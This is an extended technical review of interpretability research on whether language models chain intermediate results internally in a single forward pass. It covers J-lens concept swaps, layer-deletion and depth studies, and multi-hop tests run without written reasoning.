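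*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, collects responses that Anthropic invited, including one by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Nanda considers whether a model could answer questions such as the capital of the country that makes champagne through a form of parallel recall, adding a general "Frenchness" to a separate signal for capitals to get Paris. This resembles the single offset that Khandelwal and Pavlick found for some tasks. If the model worked this way, patching France and patching Paris should work about equally well at the same layers. Nanda thinks the timing result makes this explanation unlikely, but when Nanda reproduced the experiment on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two patches were comparably effective on some prompts.

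The timing comparison also covers only Sonnet's successful trials, so it doesn't show what happened on the questions where the swap failed. It is good evidence that the model often uses the intermediate before computing the answer, but some questions may still involve parallel recall.

### Which part of the representation the model uses

Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each intermediate concept without using the J-lens, to separate what the model uses from everything else a probe can pick up. For each concept, they averaged hidden states over prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all concepts.

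They split each probe direction into what they call its J-space component (the best approximation they could make by adding together up to 25 J-lens vectors) and the remainder. The J-space component typically explained only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. They then repeated the swap on 90 two-hop prompts using each part separately.

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
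| --- | --- |
| The J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| The J-space component of the probe | 61% |
| The rest of the probe | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space component held at its original value | 6% |

The last row gives the result of a test of how the remainder affects the answer. Later layers may use the remainder to write the new concept back into the J-space. When the researchers blocked this by holding the relevant J-space values fixed, most of the remainder's effect disappeared.

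Here the model clearly encodes far more about a concept than it uses for the task. The 6% figure is a little harder to interpret because fixing those values also keeps the original concept in place. A prompt about China would still contain a strong "China" signal that competes with the remainder's contribution. So the result shows that the remainder rarely overrides the J-space component, but it doesn't rule out that the remainder can affect the output independently.

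### Three steps of arithmetic

The best evidence for a longer chain comes from the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which Opus 4.5 correctly answers with 49. The intermediate results are 21 and 42. None of the three numbers appears in roughly the first third of the network. They then rise through the rankings together until around layer 71, where 21 reaches first place. The number 42 reaches first place about eight layers later, and 49 does so only in the final layers.

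Gurnee and colleagues checked this order with an intervention that doesn't use the lens. They averaged hidden states over many prompts where the first sum was 21, did the same for prompts where it had another value, and added the difference between the two averages at one layer at a time. Changing the 21 around layer 71 flipped the answer, but changing it much earlier or later had no effect. Changing the 42 worked around layer 79, and changing the 49 worked only in the last few layers. Nanda finds this agreement between two methods persuasive, but warns that the boundaries may be less sharp than they look. The researchers sampled only 25 layers, so the gap between 71 and 79 is about two samples.

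Anthropic's researchers also used J-lens swaps on the same calculation in Sonnet 4.5. Each swap in the table made the predicted answer the model's first choice.

| Swap | Calculation it implies | Predicted answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 becomes 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| 42 becomes 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| "doubled" becomes "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

The important comparison is between the first two rows, where inserting 63 gives different answers because different operations remain to be done. If the insertion merely pushed the model towards some number associated with 63, the answer should be the same whichever intermediate 63 replaced.

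The third row shows that the model's steps can differ from the written ones. The number 2 never appears as a separate concept in the J-space, and the model seems to merge it with the multiplication sign into a single doubling operation. Swapping the 4 or the 17 in the first addition had essentially no effect, so the model probably computes 21 outside the J-space and then puts the result there.

Merin found almost no sign that Qwen2.5-7B carried an unwritten result from one equation into the next. This doesn't directly conflict with the Claude finding, which involved different models and a calculation within a single expression. Merin also replaced states only at the positions between the equation and the answer, whereas the J-lens swaps covered every position. But the detailed tracing on Claude covers only one expression, so it doesn't show that all of Claude's mental arithmetic works this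 way.

### One country, many questions

Gurnee and colleagues tested variable routing separately, because a single successful chain isn't enough to show it. They wrote prompts that asked for France's capital, language and continent, among other things, then applied the same France-to-China swap to each. The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that one edit should have changed at most one answer if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

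The full test had four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four functions and four possible arguments per category. Swapping each argument for each of the other three gave 12 ordered swaps per function, or 192 trials across the 16 functions. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

Success varied widely by category. At normal strength, swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries, some of the time for months, rarely for animals, and in none of 48 trials for number words. When a swap failed, the model usually gave the correct answer for the original word and ranked the predicted new answer lower.

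Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. They measured presence by the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the concept's J-lens vector, which was highest for countries and lowest for number words. If the hidden state contains little of the "three" vector, exchanging it for the "five" vector changes little. Swaps of number words may fail because the model does simple operations on small numbers outside the J-space, or because it represents those numbers in directions that don't match the vectors for their tokens. The arithmetic example fits either explanation, since swaps worked on numbers the model had computed but not on the 4 and 17 it had read in the prompt.

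The country result is good evidence that many operations can read the same representation. It is less informative about multi-step reasoning, because the prompt names France and each question needs only one lookup.

### Replications on open models

Claude's weights are not public, but Anthropic released code for the lens, and other researchers have tried it on open models. Nanda replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B but was not convinced of all the finer details. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, reran the experiments on the same model. In the routing test, 42% of the 192 swaps succeeded, compared with 40% in the original. In the two-hop test, 52% succeeded, which may be close to the most one could expect, because Qwen answered only 63% of those questions correctly without any intervention.

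Wang and Reid also removed a concept without replacing it. When they removed the J-lens direction for the concept in the question, Qwen still gave 72% of the answers it had previously got right. Removing the ten directions that best reconstructed each state lowered this to 64%. In the matching controls, Qwen kept 100% and 97% of its correct answers, so the directions matter, but Qwen usually answers correctly without them. Either it can reach the answer another way or the removal is incomplete. Nanda expects ablations with the lens to remove only a fraction of a concept.

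A swap can also fail because the lens can read a concept only in later layers. In *MicroLens* (2026), Gemma-3-4B had to give the antonym of "undue". Swapping "undue" for "rural" produced "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. Before layer 18 the lens couldn't read either word, and from layer 21 later tokens had already picked up the original. For another pair, "comfortable" and "unfold", the lens first recognised "comfortable" at layer 23, so the swap couldn't work at any layer. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

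### What survives without these representations

If the J-space holds intermediate results in general, removing it should hurt performance on multi-step questions more than on other tasks. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by deleting the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, across a band of layers. They kept any direction whose token was among the model's ten most likely outputs, to avoid deleting the answer.

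With the widest band, Sonnet's accuracy on the two-hop questions fell almost to zero. The researchers also tried a wider set of tasks:

- Sonnet did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, finding answers in a passage, judging sentiment, judging grammar and picking the odd one out.
- It fell well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5 on multi-hop questions, analogies, Caesar ciphers, translation, summaries, sonnets and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.
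- On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it lost much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

The GSM8K result makes sense if written steps replace intermediate results that the model would otherwise hold internally. The number of steps doesn't fully explain the other results. Many trivia questions need only one fact, yet performance on them collapsed, while MMLU scores held up. Performance mostly held up on tasks that involve choosing or copying an answer, and mostly fell on tasks that involve producing one. The deleted directions therefore matter for much more than composition, so the drop on two-hop questions is weaker evidence for composition than the targeted swaps are.

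In a more targeted experiment, Gurnee and colleagues showed the model passages with lines of a fixed width. When the model only had to continue the text, it broke the lines in about the right place. No numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties made no difference. When they asked for the first letter of the line's character count, written as a word, numbers did appear in the lens. The model answered "F" for a line of 46 characters, and the same swap changed its answer to "S". Results were similar across 11 passages.

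The letter question is better evidence of flexible composition than the questions about spiders or France, because it takes at least two steps and the model can't have memorised the count for a particular passage. The line-breaking task shows that a model can use the same information in a way the lens doesn't reveal.

### What the lens misses

The J-lens has vectors only for single-token concepts, so it can show "phot" when the intermediate is photosynthesis but has no vector for the whole word. Gurnee and colleagues made a rough substitute by averaging hidden states from passages that lead up to a word. When they used these vectors to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, the model's answer for the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer changed from Russian to German. Swapping the vectors for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" didn't have this effect. But the substitute sometimes shows the final answer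 too early, as the tuned lens does.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) derives such vectors differently and tests swaps on five models. With vectors derived from the J-lens, the swap promoted the predicted answer in 28% to 60% of trials, depending on the model. Adding the new concept without removing the old one did nearly as well, at 20% to 58%, while removing the old one alone promoted that answer in only about 5%. Much of a swap's success may therefore come from the model's ability to use an inserted concept, which is a weaker finding than showing that the model depended on the original one.

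The lens also misses most of what happens in the model. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in Claude's hidden states. It could still be important, because the probe experiment found most of the causal effect in a similarly small share. But when the researchers used J-lens vectors to draw an attribution graph of the arithmetic problem, most of the influence on the answer flowed through parts they couldn't name. The lens is also mostly unreadable in the first third of the network, so it reveals little about how the model works out "spider". *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats the lens as a linear approximation with its own bias, and proposes a modified version that reads intermediate concepts more accurately.

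The lens is also limited as evidence for the strong claim because it lists concepts without showing how they relate. If a prompt in the invented-provinces example named several provinces and capitals, finding "Tarn" and "Osk" in the list wouldn't show that the model had linked them. The two-hop questions in these experiments all relied on facts that Claude already knew.

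## Whole-network measurements: do later layers combine results or refine a prediction?

The concept swaps in Claude test one intermediate result at a time, in questions chosen because they have one. Other researchers measure whole layers without examining what the hidden states contain. They ask how much each layer changes the residual stream, what happens when they remove a layer, and whether models use later layers more on harder problems. Most of these measurements support iterative refinement over composition, at least in the second half of the network.

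### An idea from image recognition

The refinement account predates the transformer and comes from residual networks, image classifiers in which each block of layers adds its output to a running state, much as transformer layers add to the residual stream. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) collected findings that don't fit the usual view at the time, that every layer of a deep network computes a new and more abstract set of features. Removing any layer from VGG, a network without additive connections, raised its error on a ten-way image task to around 90%, which is no better than guessing. Removing a layer from a residual network usually did little harm, as did many reorderings of the layers in a 110-layer one.

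They proposed that successive blocks estimate the same features with increasing precision. If $A_i$ is the value that feature $i$ is heading towards and $a_i^k$ is the estimate after block $k$, the early estimates should be noisy but right on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

In a 50-layer network tested on 5,000 images, the average error was close to zero in three of the four stages, and its spread shrank from block to block. This proposal still allowed for composition, because Greff and colleagues expected new features to appear between stages, where the state changes dimensions. A transformer's residual stream has the same width throughout, so it has no such boundaries between refinement at one level and the start of the next.

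Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, defined refinement in terms of the training loss. If block $j$ adds a small output $F_j(h_j)$ to the state $h_j$, then

$$\mathcal{L}(h_{j+1}) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_j) + F_j(h_j) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(h_j)$ is the loss the network would have if its final classifier were applied directly to $h_j$. Training therefore encourages each block to move the state against the gradient of this loss, which improves the prediction slightly. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that blocks in their image networks did this, especially the higher ones. In some networks, though, the lowest blocks changed the state by up to twice its own length, and removing them severely reduced performance. The researchers concluded that early blocks mostly learn new representations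 and later ones mostly refine them.

Composition and refinement should produce different measurements. In the Dallas question, a composing layer writes "Texas", which needn't make "Austin" more likely until a later layer reads it, while a refining layer should improve the prediction immediately. If layers only refine, removing one should do little harm, and neighbouring layers should be roughly interchangeable. If they compose, removing the layer that finds Texas should make the second hop fail, unless other layers can compensate. Only composition gives a reason to expect longer chains of facts to need later layers.

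### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, applied the deletion test to GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They removed one layer at a time, or swapped two neighbouring layers, and compared the predictions on a million tokens of text. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, except that disturbing the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Elsewhere, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that some neighbouring operations can run in either order.

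Along with other measurements, these results led them to propose four stages of inference:

- **Detokenization:** early layers join tokens into words and names.
- **Feature engineering:** the next layers build features from the context but make little progress towards predicting the next token.
- **Prediction ensembling:** from about halfway, many neurons each raise the scores of some tokens, rather like voters.
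- **Residual sharpening:** the last layers suppress unlikely tokens and remove features that are no longer useful.

Composition could happen in the second stage, while the third looks more like refinement. Lad and colleagues warn that the stages overlap and that their averages may hide differences between kinds of token. Averaging is a serious limitation for studying reasoning, because few tokens in ordinary text need a two-step inference. If deleting a layer changes one prediction in ten, the changed predictions could include most of those that depended on composition.

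### Skipping layers in Llama and Qwen

Csordás and colleagues measured how much later layers depend on earlier ones. Most of their results come from running Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on only ten GSM8K problems.

They first divided the size of each layer's contribution by the size of the stream it adds to, $\lVert a_l + m_l \rVert / \lVert h_l \rVert$. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The contributions changed direction at about the same place. For much of the first half, they pointed partly against the existing stream, which the researchers interpret as erasing features. After the middle, they pointed along it, strengthening what was there. This is their weakest evidence, because the stream grows as layers add to it, so a later layer has to add more to make the same relative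 change, and a small addition can still determine the answer. Qwen 3 32B also behaved differently. Its early layers seemed to collect information separately, and it began combining information across tokens only around layer 40.

The layer-skipping experiment is more informative. The researchers skipped one layer, $s$, and measured how much the contribution of a later layer, $l$, changed:

$$D(s,l) = \frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \bar{\Delta}_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert}, \qquad \Delta_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$$

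The bar marks the run with the skipped layer. They took the largest value over all positions and prompts so that a connection the model rarely uses would still count. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although it affected the model's predictions about as strongly. The late layers therefore seem to do useful work largely independently of one another, since a long chain of steps through them should have produced large values of $D$.

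In another version, the researchers skipped a layer only up to a certain position and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few near the top. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers don't compute sub-results that later tokens reuse. Part of the decline with depth comes from the architecture, because only layers above $s$ can carry what layer $s$ wrote to later tokens, and the last layer has none above it. The sharp drop near the middle is still informative. But this test doesn't apply to a second hop at the end of the Dallas question, since the model can answer "Austin" there without any later token reading the result.

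*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied a similar test to protein language models and found that their later layers also mainly refine the prediction, so the pattern is not limited to models of human language.

In the Llama experiments, some later layers also clearly built on earlier ones. When the researchers subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer, they saw strong direct effects between a few pairs of layers, some of them far apart, as they expect from mechanisms such as induction heads. The weak claim that later layers build features out of earlier ones is therefore well supported. We don't yet know whether the model chains more such steps together when a problem requires it.

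### Do harder problems use later layers?

To look for longer chains in individual prompts, Csordás and colleagues used residual erasure, which replaces the residual stream at one token, after one layer, with an uninformative average. If the answer changes, the model still needed information from that position. If the model worked through a calculation step by step across its layers, the numbers for later steps should stay important until deeper layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens of an arithmetic problem instead mattered until about the middle of the network and then lost their importance together.

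The researchers describe the result for a two-hop question as "somewhat less clear", but they again saw no sign of useful computation in the second half of the network. Each result comes from a single example. The model could also copy all the numbers to the last position and combine them there, and erasing the original positions would not reveal those later steps. In the skipping experiment, late layers depended only weakly on each other, which makes a long chain of steps there less likely but doesn't rule out a short one.

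For a more systematic test, they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect $e_l$ on later tokens:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

The test used 20 problems from each difficulty level of MATH, a set of complex maths problems, and 20 questions for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of factual questions. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of hops. The results were the same for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models and for three Qwen 3 models.

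However, the score leaves out the position where the model would most need to combine the hops, which is where it chooses the answer's first token. The researchers split the text at points inside the answer to separate earlier tokens from later ones, so they measured only effects after that position. MATH has a different problem, because a difficult solution can consist of many easy steps when the model writes them out.

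They also asked whether a deeper model computes anything that a shallower one doesn't. They trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. But they compared only one pair of models, and both might be combining earlier results in later layers. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) describes small transformers whose layers follow the steps of an algorithm called belief propagation. Deeper versions spread the same steps over all their layers, but a model still needed a minimum depth to predict well. A computation spread over more layers can therefore still include several steps that depend on earlier ones.

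Extra layers seem to be useful. Csordás and colleagues found that, across 132 open models, deeper ones performed better even after controlling for width.

Their most interesting exception was a group of 244-million-parameter models they trained from scratch on arithmetic, all of which used more depth for deeper steps. The effect was stronger when training scored only the answers, not the questions, and in models that reuse the same layers. By contrast, fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on similar problems had little effect. It seemed to make later layers more important, but individual examples showed a change only at the last one or two tokens before the answer.

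The from-scratch result is based on four examples that the researchers inspected by eye, but it agrees with the blog post on combining rotations and reflections, where scoring only the answer helped a transformer learn to work step by step. Ordinary pretraining, which scores every token, may partly explain why language models don't adjust their depth.

### Larger models and long reasoning

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) measures where the change near the middle of the network happens. One of its measures defines effective depth as the layer where layers' contributions switch from pointing against the residual stream to pointing along it. The table gives this depth as a fraction of the network's total depth. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and AIME24 is a set of competition maths problems for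 high-school students. The last two models in the table were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to write long chains of thought.

| Model | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 28 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
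| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 48 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the fraction stays about the same regardless of model size, task difficulty or training in long reasoning. The long-reasoning models probably do better by writing more tokens, without using more depth for each one.

The table does show a small effect of task. In all four Instruct models, the change came three to five layers later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag. But it came slightly earlier on AIME24 than on GSM8K, even though the AIME problems are much harder, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the differences. They may reflect the style of the text.

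Their other two measures use the logit lens, and the researchers acknowledge that their metrics are somewhat unstable. One of these two measures gave the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model an effective depth of 1 layer on GSM8K, 20 on HellaSwag and 24 on AIME24. A measure that varies this much could easily miss a difference of two or three layers.

### A chain of family relations

Curth and colleagues suspected that earlier tests were too loosely controlled to detect whether models adapt to difficulty. They tested pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters on stories that state a chain of 2 to 10 family relations and stop just before the answer, as in "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's". The length of the chain determines the difficulty, and the model must answer with a single token. They used 100 stories of each length.

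With the logit lens, family words became readable about two-thirds of the way through the network. In most of the smaller models, accuracy then began to rise at the same layer for every chain length. In some of the larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the rise began several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Csordás and colleagues had looked for this pattern on other tasks and not found it.

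Activation patching gave a slightly different result. The researchers changed one relation in a story, then restored the original hidden state at one layer and position to locate the information. In longer stories, information about the changed relation left its own token at an earlier layer. The models therefore used more layers to combine information mainly by starting at an earlier layer. A score that rises only when later layers become more important would not detect this change.

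The patching stories mostly involved brothers and sisters. A brother's brother is usually another brother, so a ten-hop chain of siblings may need far fewer than ten steps. The researchers also kept every story in which the change altered the model's answer, whether or not the answer was right. The results therefore describe how information moves through the model, but not always how it moves during a correct inference.

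They also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories in two ways. Full fine-tuning changed every weight. LoRA used small added matrices to adjust only the attention layers, which preserved the models' general language ability. Both methods taught the models to solve new stories of the same lengths as those in training.

After full fine-tuning, accuracy rose at later layers for longer chains, which was the clearest sign of adaptive depth in the study. The LoRA models reached their answers at similar layers for every chain length, although patching showed that they too mixed information over more layers in longer stories. Yet only the LoRA models stayed accurate on chains of 11 to 15 relations. Curth and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning taught the models to use all their layers on the training lengths, which left no spare layers for longer chains. Longer stories may also contain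 shortcuts, since every family tree has only three generations. Still, the models that most clearly used more layers for longer chains generalised worse, so in this study that pattern was not a sign of a more general procedure.

In both kinds of fine-tuned model, information about early relations passed through the tokens of later relations. The models seemed to combine relations while processing the story, before the question. Combining them early is less useful for pretrained models, because they can't predict which question will follow the story.

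### Easy and hard tokens

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and found large differences in depth between tokens. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the", compared with about a third at the last layer. Later layers replaced about 80% of those early guesses. The researchers call this "guess then refine".

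This is refinement in a looser sense than Greff and colleagues use, where blocks improve estimates of the same feature. Replacing "the" with "Austin" is more than a small correction, and the layers in between could have computed Texas as an intermediate step. The early guesses are also weak evidence about how the model works. A lens trained to predict the final output does best by choosing common words when it has almost no information about the context. Gupta and colleagues checked for bias by greatly reducing how often training updated the lens on the most common token. That token still dominated the early predictions, which suggests that the early states contain little information about the context, but isn't evidence that later layers use the guesses.

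Their comparison of tokens is more useful. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, words such as "the" reached the top of the ranking around layer 5 of 32 on average, whereas nouns and verbs took until about layer 20. When Pythia gave a three-token fact such as "New York City", the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once a model has written "New York", it hardly needs to recall anything to continue with "City". The depth score therefore leaves out the token that probably needs the most layers, because it excludes the first token of an answer.

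The researchers also found two phases in multiple-choice questions. The models first moved all the valid options, such as A to D, to the top of the ranking and then chose among them. To check this without the lens, the researchers took hidden states from a task whose answers were "positive" and "negative" and inserted them while the model processed multiple-choice questions. The model still answered with a letter after an insertion at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" after one at a late layer. Identifying the kind of answer and choosing one therefore happen at different depths, but the experiment doesn't show that the second phase uses a sub-result as a second hop would.

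### Which tasks suffer when a layer is missing

If composition matters mainly for a minority of tokens, removing layers should most damage tasks that depend on those tokens. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU but a clear effect on maths. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found similar differences between tasks after removing single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B.

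On HellaSwag, only the early layers of Llama mattered much. The same was true when the model had to look up a value in a list of pairs, where removing one of the first layers could lower accuracy by 80 percentage points. On GSM8K, removing certain middle or deep layers sharply reduced accuracy, by more than 50 points in the worst cases for Qwen.

The scoring method can also change which layers seem important. When Song and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the given options, only the earliest layers seemed important. Removing middle and deeper layers also substantially hurt performance on the same benchmark when the model had to generate its answer.

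They take this as evidence that reasoning depends on depth, but a long generated answer can also fail because of a single serious error. Suppose that removing a layer introduces such an error at 1% of tokens. A 200-token solution would have only a 13% chance of avoiding one ($0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$), even if the layer had nothing to do with reasoning. The last layer of Qwen3-8B was also one of the most important for GSM8K, and disabling certain single heads there lowered the score by about 60 points. No layer follows it, so it can't be supplying an intermediate result to a later layer in the same forward pass.

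*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) avoids accumulating errors by scoring only the first token of the answer to simple arithmetic problems. Removing layers near the middle still caused substantial drops, so errors building up over a long text don't fully explain the damage to maths. In the same study, removing certain layers severely reduced performance on GSM8K and a coding test but hurt summarisation less. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing only two or three layers eliminated the gains that models normally get from longer written reasoning.

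Calculation therefore depends on middle layers that many other tasks can do without. This would be expected if later layers combine earlier results, but single-step arithmetic could also depend on the middle layers if they held many narrow rules of the kind Nikankin and colleagues found. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare one-step and two-step problems that use the same operations.

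### Composition in the middle layers

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) try to measure composition more directly. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied the second-hop failure.) They recorded the size of every attention head's output as Qwen3-8B-Base generated answers to ten GSM8K questions. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information about the next token's values was available only from the two heads together, and how much was available from either one alone. Heads with a high score for joint information, which they call composition-oriented, were concentrated in the middle layers.

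A high composition score means that the sizes of two heads' outputs jointly predict the next values. The heads needn't be combining facts, since the size of an output doesn't show what information it contains. Where the scores are high also depends on which components are included. For MLPs alone, the scores grew stronger towards later intermediate layers.

Further experiments make the result more convincing. In one, the model read sequences with patterns such as ABBA, made from two non-overlapping sets of words. A probe trained to identify the pattern in one set worked best on the other when it read the contributions of middle layers. The words themselves became harder to decode in the same layers. This fits the finding of Yang and Campbell's group that heads in the middle layers handle abstract roles, though a probe alone can't show that the model uses the pattern.

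In the other experiment, the researchers removed attention heads from Gemma3-12B-IT. Accuracy fell most when they removed the composition-oriented heads first, less when they removed heads at random, and least when they removed the opposite kind first. The score therefore identifies heads that matter for reasoning tasks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show what algorithm those heads carry out.

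They also repeated the layer-skipping measurement of Csordás and colleagues, and found that skipping middle layers disturbed later ones the most. The two studies' measurements are compatible, even though the studies seem to disagree about whether models compose, because a model could build and combine features up to some point in the middle and mostly refine its prediction after that.

### Does constant effective depth rule out composition?

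Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from which tokens they measured. If three tokens in a 200-token solution each used ten more layers than usual, the average over the solution would rise by only 0.15 layers. Csordás and colleagues avoided this in their skipping experiments by taking the largest effect at any position, but a harder problem can't raise that maximum much if even an easy problem contains one token that relies on deep layers. Curth and colleagues avoided both problems by measuring a single answer token, and they found some adaptation.

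The studies also defined difficulty differently. The levels in MATH and the step from GSM8K to AIME24 reflect how hard problems are for people, which may depend more on finding an approach than on the number of dependent steps. The family stories control the number of relations, but not how many of them require nontrivial inference.

Even a constant effective depth would be compatible with several kinds of composition. The small transformers that learned to combine two memorised facts always found the bridge entity in their lower layers and used it in their upper ones, so they composed on every two-hop question with the same depth each time. Pointer doubling would need so few extra layers for longer chains that a score based on 20 examples could easily miss the difference. And a model that can't solve four-hop questions in one forward pass need not show extra depth on them, since it may be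 failing at the second hop or relying on a shortcut.

Constant depth is better evidence against the strong claim, at least the version in which a general procedure uses another layer or group of layers for each additional step. If Llama and Qwen were solving the longer MQuAKE questions this way, they should have shown a clear increase in depth, but they didn't. The increase in the family stories was modest and appeared in only some pretrained models.

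Even if later layers refine a prediction, earlier layers may still combine results. In the experiments by Biran and colleagues, both the bridge entity and the answer became readable, on average, in the first half of LLaMA 3 70B's layers. The boundary between combining and refining may lie elsewhere in other models. In Claude Opus 4.5, the intermediate results of the arithmetic problem took effect well past the middle of the network, where Llama's layers seem to do little except refine the prediction.

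## Behavioural tests with no written reasoning

The simplest way to test how many dependent steps a model gets right in one forward pass is to ask a question with several hops, make the model answer immediately and check the answer. Measurements of depth can't show this. The test sets a lower bound on what one forward pass can achieve, and well-chosen questions can rule out particular shortcuts. It also works on models whose weights are private, which include most of the strongest ones. However, it can't identify the mechanism, because the answer "Austin" looks the same whether or not the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

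A wrong answer is less informative than a right one, because the model might combine facts well in general but fail to retrieve one that the question requires, or it might have succeeded with a different prompt.

### The newest models

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does far better on these tests than the company's earlier models. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 hand-written prompts. Subramani instructed both models to give the final answer as their first token, and OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for all 540 samples from each model.

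Four of the questions form a series. Each involves an inventor whom a capital city's airport is named after, and asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The easiest version names the capital, Belgrade. The others add earlier steps, so the model has to work out the capital first. The step counts below include each lookup and the counting of letters.

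| Where the question starts | Steps | Astra | Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube, whose last capital downstream is Belgrade | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, whose longest river is the Danube | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein, whose birthplace is Ulm | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Each row comes from 20 or 50 runs of a single question, so the percentages measure only how reliably a model answers that particular five-step question. Lucky guesses are also fairly likely, because most surnames have four to ten letters, which leaves only about seven elements to choose from. Astra's 20% in the last row could be mostly guessing. Guessing doesn't easily explain the rest of the column, since a model that tends to give the same guess should score about the same wherever the question starts.

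Parallel recall is harder to exclude. The words "inventor", "airport" and "Danube" might together be enough for the model to recall the right name without first identifying Belgrade. Subramani accepts that Astra may skip steps on some questions but thinks this unlikely for most. He puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one fact is fairly obscure. Sol's limit was closer to two or three. Subramani calls the study unsystematic, but Astra was no worse than Sol on any of the 24 prompts.

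*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports a larger set of tests without a chain of thought ("no-CoT"). On 1,000 lookup problems, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra 100%, even with ten hops. The word "lookup" suggests that the prompt supplies the links. If so, Astra may not be taking ten steps in a row, since pointer doubling could cover ten hops in five layers by Sanford and colleagues' construction.

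The same researchers estimate that, without written reasoning, Astra has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The Astra estimate is very rough because the model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. To compensate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. Without these, the estimate was two and a half hours. Both estimates are weak evidence about composition, because a problem can take a person a long time without containing a long chain of dependent steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a big increase in what the model can do without reasoning, including on tasks that require an immediate numerical answer.

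Astra may be a looped model, which runs some of its layers more than once for each token, rather than an ordinary transformer. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes it this way, but Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, cautions that the original report may be based on a misunderstanding of the technique. If the report is right, we can't infer from Astra's scores what a model can do when it runs each layer only once per token, and the results for earlier models are better evidence.

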